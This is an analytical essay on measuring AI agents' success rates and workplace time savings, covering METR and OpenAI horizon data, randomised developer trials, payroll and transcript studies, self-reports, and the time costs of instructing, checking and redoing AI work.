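Both rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. Such a change could raise the success rate if researchers learned to stop delegating tasks that agents can't do, or lower it if they came to trust agents with harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

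The kind of work again made a large difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Success rates for the two length groups differed by only 11 percentage points in October. Knowing the type of task would therefore help more in predicting whether an agent will finish it at OpenAI than knowing whether it takes three hours or six. Different types of task may also differ in length, so these figures can't completely separate the two effects.

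Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the work look tidier than it is, because success is hard to establish when a task's goal is vague. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

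OpenAI also compared agent labour with human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Even that reading overstates what the figure shows, because running time includes failed attempts.

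The November report allows a rough estimate of what the running time is worth. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents add about 0.67 of a workday for each day a person works. Spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, that makes eight hours of running time worth about one hour of a researcher's time. The answers are hypothetical and the survey was small, so the true value could easily be several times higher or lower, but only a very large error would make an agent-workday equal to a human one.

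Google has reported on its own research in less detail. The safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that agents are automating some components of AI research and development while people remain involved, and that AI has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. A prominent attack on METR's chart also takes one of its internal horizons from Google's data on how Google staff use AI.

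### Do benchmarks overstate the horizon thirtyfold?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. For the same models, this horizon is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The gap is larger when the internal figures are compared with the best models available on September 1, 2026. The ECI gives those models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

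Twelve minutes is roughly consistent with agents finishing almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, though it seems surprisingly short. If the typical task takes about three hours in the shorter group (2.8, the geometric mean of two and four) and twice that in the longer one, a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October rates has a b of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it requires extending the curve far below two hours.

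METR's own measurements give a similar ratio. A 50% horizon of 40 hours with b = 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 30 times 16 minutes. At 50% success, the ratio would be 18. Naam's choice of the 80% level makes the gap look larger, but most of it remains at 50%.

Naam records three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection is serious for the ratios of 133 and 177. With a curve of ordinary steepness, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks, but METR's November measurements for the best models were about one working week. Those ratios are therefore probably about three times too high. The objection is much less serious for the ratios of 33 and 41, which METR's data roughly support.

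Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead of its competitors that the best models are much better at real work than the figures from OpenAI and Google suggest. But that would not explain why those two companies' models do so much worse at work than on benchmarks. Anthropic's published data don't settle the matter either. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so Claude could still need help with most of the work. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

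The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is much stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as making an unsound idea work or finding a bug in a system the agent can't access. METR's self-contained tasks should include few of these. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the October rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 34. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would rise to 77 minutes, and METR's eight hours would be about 6 times as long, down from 30. The 15% and 30% figures are only illustrations, but they show that an 80% horizon on real work is extremely sensitive to the share of impossible tasks.

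Whose hours the estimates refer to could matter even more. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the project, a three-hour task there would take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and a thirtyfold gap would shrink to between 1.7 and 6. This correction would explain the discrepancy, but it wouldn't make the agents more useful to a manager at OpenAI, for whom insiders' hours are the right measure because the staff are insiders.

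The definitions of success differ too. In OpenAI's November figures, a task doesn't count as a success if the agent needed an intervention. Stopping to ask which dataset to use counts as needing one, even if the agent then does the task perfectly. A METR task would have named the dataset. Some tasks therefore don't count as successes because their instructions were incomplete, which a company can partly fix by writing better ones.

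Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's published rates seem to support this at 80% success, where the same calculation gives a horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's chart. The 80% horizon grew less because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Agents were finishing twice as many three-hour tasks in October as in March, so it would be odd to conclude from the 80% horizon that progress had almost stopped.

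Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office. But these data don't support the stronger claim that agents are more than thirty times less capable at real work, because impossible tasks and the choice of human baseline could each account for most of the ratio. To settle it, researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents and to the company's own staff, time the staff, and have experienced people judge the results without knowing who produced them.

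For the team that reported 400 hours saved, OpenAI's rates are a more realistic starting point than the published horizon. They imply that agents finish about 40% of four-hour tasks without help. If the team's work is similar, the agent completed about 40 of the 100 tasks alone, saving 160 hours, and the other 60 either needed someone's time or produced nothing usable. If the tasks are mostly like monitoring a training run, the agent could have completed closer to 79 (316 hours). If they are more like writing the code that serves a model, it could have completed 25 (100 hours). The team can narrow this range by picking 30 of the 100 results at random and asking someone who knows the work whether they would have accepted each one without changes.

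## How time savings at work are measured

To calculate a time saving, researchers need the time a task takes without AI (T₀) and with it (T₁), but nobody can observe both for the same task. Every method therefore has to estimate T₀, and the methods differ mainly in how well they do so.

| Method | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People record it as they work | People record it on similar tasks, which chance assigned to be done without AI |
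| Company or payroll records | Usually missing, since the records show output, paid hours or earnings | Researchers infer it from firms or workers that have not adopted AI |
| AI transcripts | Researchers estimate it from the times of a user's messages | An AI model guesses |
| Workers' own reports | The worker remembers or guesses | The worker guesses |

The team that reported 400 hours saved used none of these methods, since it guessed T₀ and ignored T₁.

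### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

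Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. AI was allowed on 136 of them, and for those developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

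Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

For every 100 hours the developers spent on tasks with AI, their own estimate implies that the same work would have taken 125 hours without it, a saving of 25 hours. The measurements imply that it would have taken 84 hours, so using AI added 16.

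The developers could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. One possible reason is that some found working with AI less effortful and may have mistaken less effort for less time.

Even in this trial, developers reported their own hours for each task, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. They also recorded their screens, and METR labelled 143 hours of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle.

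Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. An unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown, because developers who used an editor like their usual one were also slower.

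With so few tasks, the coin tosses happened to give the AI group slightly harder ones, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI before correcting for this, and 19% longer after. The lower end of the interval, 2%, is close to no effect, so the trial is stronger evidence that the developers were wrong about a 20% saving than that AI slowed them by any particular amount.

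The result is for tools used from February to June 2025 and may not hold for current ones. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate falls with task length at a typical rate, its 50-minute horizon implies that it would complete about a third of two-hour tasks on its own. It would complete fewer of the two-hour tasks in this study, because work that takes a maintainer two hours can take METR's contractors a day or more. By November 2026, the best models had horizons nearly 50 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

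Measured time savings also depend heavily on the choice of people and tasks. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In the earlier trial, freelancers completed a standard task, writing a very basic web server, 56% faster with AI, and less experienced developers benefited more. Becker and colleagues consider this task unlike most software work and probably similar to code that the AI had seen in training. Both trials can be right, but a company whose staff know their systems well should expect results closer to METR's than to the freelancers', at least with tools of the same generation.

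### Why the follow-up could not give a reliable number

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

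Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was bias. By late 2025 many developers relied on agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and the trial asked them to do half their tasks without such agents.

| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI | Too small: the people who expect most from AI are missing |
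| In surveys, 30 to 50% of developers said they withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too small: the tasks with the largest expected savings are missing |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small: lower pay probably made people more likely to refuse or to withhold tasks |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
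| Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to report the time for each task | Unclear, but too small if they counted the same hour twice |
| Some developers produced work of different quality with AI | Unclear: it depends on which version was better |

METR concludes that refusals and withheld tasks make the estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect. The direction of the last three biases is inferred from how the trial compares times.

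Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large saving. One developer admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such job and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. Together they take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long job, the trial will show no saving.

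Running several agents at once also makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a developer with two agents finishes both in the same hour. The true speed uplift is 2. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the trial records two hours of work both with and without AI, so it shows no saving. Reporting only the minutes of active attention would capture the saving, but those minutes are hard to remember.

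METR notes that the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. That seems right, and the data are too weak to treat the 18% as a measured speed-up or the 4% as evidence that agents barely help. The refusals could reflect real gains, a dislike of tedious work or a growing dependence on AI.

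The design will probably work less well as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it. METR has suggested running shorter experiments with better pay, and assigning each developer to work either only with AI or only without it. METR's fixed-task pilot, published in November 2026, avoids two of the problems, since everyone had the same task and nobody had to work without AI. But it compares two AI models, so it provides no T₀, which is needed to calculate hours saved.

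### What company and payroll records add

Records cover far more people than a trial can, and researchers don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. But adoption is not random, and the records rarely show how long a task took.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in output at firms that adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This removes any trend that affects all firms alike. It assumes that, without AI, output at the adopting firms would have changed in the same way as at the others. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but it is plausible if the timing of adoption depended mostly on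 how long legal and security approval took.

After firms adopted coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30% and the number of pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) rose by 23%. The number of completed tickets and projects rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton looked for signs that tickets had become bigger and found none. They attribute the gap between code produced and work completed to a bottleneck in code review.

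A company that counted lines of code would therefore report a gain at least two and a half times as large as one that counted finished tickets. This problem is common in research too. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically uses about five. Becker and colleagues add that AI can increase counts of code or pull requests without any gain in productivity, because it may write longer code for the same function and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. In their trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was available.

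The comparison group matters as much as the measure. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' activity logs, found that developers typed more characters over time whether or not they used AI, though the increase was larger for AI users. A company that only compared its AI users before and after adoption would attribute the whole increase to AI, even though typing also increased among non-users.

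The most extensive study outside software, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The respondents came from 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly help, including accountants, teachers, lawyers, office clerks and software developers. Statistics Denmark could match each respondent to official payroll records, so the study shows whether chatbot users' paid hours or earnings differ from those of other workers.

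*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an update of an earlier study, tracks workers' earnings and recorded hours to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change measurably compared with those of similar non-users, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

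This result is consistent with chatbots saving time. In the survey, 85% of users said they put saved time into other tasks at work, which leaves their paid hours unchanged, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The payroll data do rule out the common interpretation that when hours are saved, the employer pays for fewer hours. The data also predate the wide use of agents, so they provide little evidence about firms using 2026 tools.

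### Estimates from AI transcripts

AI companies and their customers have records of what people asked an AI to do, so they can estimate time savings with little effort. Anthropic has used such records to estimate productivity gains from conversations with Claude. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

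Deng estimated T₁ by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once even if several agents were running, which avoids the double counting that affected the second trial. The method can still underestimate T₁, because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing. It can also overestimate T₁, because typing one line and then stopping work adds ten minutes.

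T₀ is a language model's guess at how long an experienced engineer with full knowledge of the project would have needed to produce the successful results. The model read a summary of each transcript, with the code changes, and was instructed to count failed or abandoned work as zero. Dividing T₀ by T₁ gave each person a time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

Deng describes the factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. To check the model's estimates, METR staff made their own for 34 transcripts. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but most were higher, and averaging over thousands of transcripts does not remove that bias. Staff also know their own specialities and would often have been faster than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates. When several of them estimated their own daily speed-up,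 every answer was below the calculated one.

People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts also leave out the tasks they do by hand. People also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight code submissions, the person who made them judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. For such work, T₀ is time nobody would have spent, even if the model estimates it accurately.

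The person with the highest factor ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Deng suggests that METR's first trial may have understated what AI can do because its design treated tasks one at a time. The transcripts don't establish this, because someone skilled with agents may both run more of them and get more out of each, and the extra tasks may be worth less. But they show that a trial of single tasks and a log of parallel ones can produce very different results for the same tool.

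A transcript estimate can distinguish a speed-up of 1.5 times from one of 15, but it is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 from 2. A company therefore should not multiply the estimated time saved by a wage and put the result in its accounts.

### What workers report

Most figures for hours saved are based on asking people. In the Danish study, users said that chatbots saved them an average of 25 minutes on each day they used them. Humlum and Vestergaard combined these answers with how often people used chatbots and estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour of a 37-hour week. This is the study's widely quoted figure of 3%. It relies on what workers remembered, not on payroll records, so it can be no more accurate than their memories.

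The averages differ greatly between jobs. Marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported saving 6.8% of their hours, while teachers whose schools did not encourage it reported saving 0.6%. A survey of American workers by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found an average saving of 5.4% of hours among users. Two large surveys have therefore found that the typical saving was a few per cent when tools were mostly chatbots.

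METR's first trial is the best reason to doubt such reports, because it measured both how much time people believed they had saved and how long their work actually took. Their beliefs were off by 39 percentage points, and they thought they had saved time when they had lost it. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite evidence that users of Microsoft's Copilot overstate their savings, in which case 2.8% would be an upper limit. In *Evolving with AI*, 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had increased their productivity, but this kind of figure doesn't show whether the gains were real or the developers were mistaken, as METR's were.

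People who know about the problem may answer differently. In a METR (2026) survey on how much AI raises the value of people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because accurate answers are known to be hard to get.

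Self-reports are not always the highest estimates, though. The speed-ups that METR's staff reported for themselves were lower than the language model's estimates. No fixed discount would correct self-reports, because the error measured in METR's trial comes from 16 programmers doing one kind of work with tools that are now old. Self-reports are most useful for comparing groups who answered the same question, such as marketers and teachers, because errors that affect both groups equally cancel out.

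### How large savings on a task become small savings in a week

The Danish users' 2.8% is well below the gains of more than 15% that experiments often find. Most of the difference comes from what each percentage refers to. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 37%, about 10 minutes per task, and a study that found a 15% productivity gain among customer and IT support agents.

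For someone whose tasks stay the same, the share of the week that AI saves is:

share of the week saved = share of the week spent on tasks done with AI × reduction in time on those tasks

Both shares refer to the week as it was without AI. If a person used to spend 2.8 hours of a 37-hour week on writing that AI now helps with, and AI cuts that time by 37%, the person saves about an hour, or 2.8% of the week. Even an AI that did this writing instantly would save only 2.8 hours.

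In Denmark, the typical user used a chatbot every third or fourth day. On those days, users reported saving 6 to 7% of their working time. Over all days, they spent 2.2% of their working hours actively using chatbots. If they spent no other time on the tasks they used chatbots for, a saving of 2.8% would mean that they did those tasks about 2.3 times as fast. The true speed-up is probably lower, because people keep editing after they close the chatbot. In the writing experiment, participants took about three minutes to get a draft and then spent another 14 improving it.

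Differences between experiments and ordinary workplaces explain some of the remaining gap. Experiments have concentrated on the occupations where chatbots help most, and teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported only about half the savings of workers in those occupations. Reported benefits were also 10 to 40% larger where employers encouraged chatbot use, and experiments resemble those workplaces more than average ones.

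The same arithmetic applies to heavy users. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, working four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings, which go no faster. The day's work would once have taken 20 hours, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. Applying the factor of four to the whole day would overstate that total by 12 hours.

### Checking a reported saving

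The team's 400 hours depend on the estimate that each task would have taken a person four hours. If staff overestimate this time, T₀, by as much as METR's developers did, whose estimates implied 125 hours for work that needed 84, the true average is about 2.7 hours. Gross hours saved would then be about 270, or 108 if the agent completed only 40 of the tasks alone, as OpenAI's success rates suggest. This correction to T₀ comes from a very different group, so these numbers only indicate how much a plausible error in estimating it can matter.

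The team could get a better estimate by running its own trial. It would list next month's 100 tasks in advance, toss a coin to decide whether staff use the agent on each one, and have them log their time on all of them. This would show whether the agent halves the time, but probably not whether it saves a fifth. METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, and 100 tasks that vary as much would give an interval nearly 60 points wide. Several months of data would narrow it, provided that nobody kept the best tasks for the agent.

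For a saving that someone else reports, these questions cover the main ways in which the number can go wrong:

1. Where does the time without AI come from: a log, a comparison group, an AI model's guess or a worker's?
2. Did chance decide which tasks people did with AI, or did people choose the ones that suited it?
3. Who refused to take part, and which tasks did people withhold, abandon or leave out of the count?
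4. Did anyone write down the tasks before the work began, so that AI could not change what counted as one?
5. How does the figure treat waiting time, and hours in which several agents were running?
6. Is it a percentage of one task, of a day on which people used AI, or of all paid hours, and does it cover all staff or only users?
7. Did finished work, paid hours or costs change as well, compared with similar groups that did not use AI?
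8. Which AI systems did people use, in which months, and how wide is the confidence interval?

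## Subtracting the time spent instructing, checking and repairing

Unlike the gross figure, net hours saved allow for the time people spend on the AI's work:

net hours saved = human time replaced − instructing − checking − repairing or redoing

Suppose the team that reported 400 hours saved spends half an hour instructing the agent on each task and an hour checking each result. Over 100 tasks, that takes 50 hours of instructing and 100 hours of checking. If 20 results fail the check and staff redo them by hand at four hours each, that adds another 80 hours. The net saving is 170 hours, not 400.

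An error in the four-hour estimate per task changes net hours by a larger percentage than gross hours. If the true time is 2.7 hours, as in the earlier correction for overestimates, gross hours fall by a third, but net hours fall by more than 60%, to 66, because instructing and checking take as long as before.

### The success rate at which delegation breaks even

Let H be the time a task takes by hand, I the time spent instructing the AI, C the time spent checking, and p the probability that the result is good enough to use. If staff redo every failed task from scratch, the net saving per task is:

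H − I − C − (1 − p) × H = p × H − I − C

Delegation therefore saves time only if p is greater than (I + C) / H. For the team this is 1.5 / 4, or 37.5%. Its success rate of 80% is well above that, but OpenAI's figures suggested that agents finish about 40% of four-hour tasks without help. At 40%, the team would save 10 hours in the month. If staff could fix each failed result in two hours instead of starting again, the team would save 130 hours at the same 40% success rate.

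*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of calculation, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The study was done for OpenAI, which sells all four models in the table. Experts reported that the tasks took 404 minutes on average, and other experts took 109 minutes on average to assess an AI's result. In the calculation, an expert reviews the AI's work and then does the whole task by hand unless the AI's version is better than a human expert's.

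| Model | AI's version better | Speed-up ignoring review | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, so the break-even success rate is (4.5 + 109) / 404, or 28%. GPT-4o's success rate is below this, so using it slows the expert down, even though it produces drafts faster than any of the other models. Retrying helps only above the break-even rate, because below it each attempt takes more time than it is expected to save. The last column also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In METR's data, repeated runs on the same task usually either all succeeded or all failed, so retries may help less than the table suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues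 expect them to help more, because an expert can improve the instructions after each failure.

The calculation lowers the estimated savings by counting drafts that are only as good as the expert's as failures, but raises them by leaving out the time spent writing instructions and assuming that reviewers never miss a failure. Newer models also do much better. According to One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts on 72% of tasks. With the times above, that would save 177 minutes per task, close to One Useful Thing's own estimate of about three hours.

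Even a perfect model would give far less than a 90-fold speed-up. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if every draft were acceptable, an expert who still reviewed each one would work at most 3.6 times as fast. Review takes up 30% of the time per task with GPT-5 and would take up 96% with a perfect model, so further gains would have to come from faster checking.

### Why some work is slow to check

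How long it takes to check work depends on how easy errors are to spot, which may have little to do with how long the work took. A mathematician can spend months on a proof, but if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step. A person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Rejecting a bad proof takes almost no human time, so delegation can save time even if most attempts fail.

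A legal memo takes much longer to check because the reviewer has to look up each case it cites, read enough to see whether the case supports the argument, and search for important cases that the memo leaves out. That search may be most of the work of writing the memo. A data analysis can be even harder to check, because a mistake may not be visible in the result. If a filter drops all refunded orders, the total still looks plausible, and a reviewer may find the mistake only by rebuilding the calculation.

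If instructing an agent takes half an hour, delegating a four-hour task that takes a minute to check breaks even at a success rate of 13%. If the check takes three hours, the break-even rate rises to 87.5%, and if it takes more than three and a half hours, delegating loses time even when the agent always succeeds. People may then delegate the task only if they can trust the result without a full check. METR notes that some tasks that are hard to verify and need high reliability are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%.

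Checking time also falls slowly as AI improves. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent looking for an error against the harm of missing it. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, an AI that makes a tenth as many errors shortens the optimal check by only about 12 minutes, until errors are rare enough to skip the check altogether. This result is theoretical, but it explains why a much more accurate AI might save a reviewer little time.

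A team also needs evidence before it stops checking. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of results are wrong, it would need to check about 300 results in a row without finding an error, which is three months of work for the team in the example.

### How skipping checks raises the recorded saving

The identity subtracts a failure's cost only if someone notices the failure. The team's recorded saving therefore depends on how well it checks:

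| | All 20 failures caught | 5 failures missed | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross hours | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Instructing | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Checking | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Redoing | −80 | −60 | 0 |
| Recorded net hours | 170 | 190 | 350 |
| Failed results passed on | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The team can more than double its recorded saving by not checking at all, so a manager who rewards staff for hours saved also rewards them for skipping checks, even if unintentionally.

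Part of the increase is an accounting error. A failed result has not replaced four hours of human work, so the team should subtract those hours from the gross figure. This correction brings the saving back to 170 hours with five missed failures, and gives 270 hours with no checking. Staff really did save the extra 100 hours by not checking, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage 20 bad results do.

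In Lijo's example of this problem, two analysts each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Anyone who only timed them would conclude that the second analyst saved 28 minutes more.

Something similar can happen across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The firm roughly reached this target after ten months. Total pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and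 the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

This change was not visible in the count of merged pull requests. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of their code changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that many defects do not lead to a reversal, and that the reversal rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

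Checking can decline even when reviewers are careful. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose members divide their time between checking AI drafts and other work. As the backlog grows, each minute of checking delays more tasks, so the best policy is to let more drafts through unchecked. Some of the errors in those drafts later create extra work, which adds to the backlog.

### When colleagues do the checking

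The person who uses the AI may record time saved while someone else spends time dealing with the result. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp call one form of this "workslop", meaning AI-generated content that passes for good work but does little to advance the task (MacLellan, 2025). The best-known figures are in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, which reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers. In the survey, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that each case took about two hours to deal with, and BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month.

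BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results because it presents its own platform as a remedy. The survey also relied on workers' guesses about which material came from an AI. Most importantly, the two hours are not all extra time, since colleagues' work takes time to deal with even when they write it themselves. A BetterUp scientist told AB magazine that each case took about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI, which is about a sixth of the two hours.

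The monetary figures need a similar correction. BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year, but $186 a month for every employee would come to $22 million a year. The two figures agree if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop. If the $186 also covers the full two hours, the extra cost due to AI is about $31 a month for each recipient, or $12 averaged over all staff.

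Other surveys confirm that some work moves to colleagues. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described recipients having to verify, cut down or redo AI material that the sender had not reviewed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, which sells coding tools and employs some of the researchers. Of those who answered, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected came from an AI, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled such material.

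Technical staff in the same survey who used coding agents reported a median saving of 10 hours in the past week. The question asked only about the respondent's own tool, so the answers leave out time spent on colleagues' AI material. Subtracting 1.6 hours for that work would still leave most of the saving, though both figures are self-reported and cover somewhat different groups.

Checking AI output probably takes up more time for people whose job includes a lot of review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. Of the respondents who had also worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. In addition, 47% said their reviews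 now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) both find that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, but this doesn't show that agents' code takes less work to review. Time to merge mostly measures waiting, and a pull request that nobody reads can merge at once. The first study also finds that people review agents' pull requests less often, though the gap is narrowing, and the second finds that pull requests from four of five agents draw more comments than people's do. At the firm that He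 and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developers.

### Why fewer failures may not mean less repair

Better AI should need fewer repairs, but repair time may fall more slowly than the number of failures. METR explains that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. A better agent no longer makes easily fixed mistakes such as a wrong file name. Its remaining failures are more likely to be ones like a mistaken assumption early in a project, which someone has to trace through everything the agent built on it.

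Suppose a new agent fails on 10 of the team's tasks instead of 20, but staff now spend three hours trying to trace each fault before they give up and spend four hours redoing the task. Repairs take 70 hours instead of 80, so halving the failures raises the net saving only from 170 hours to 180.

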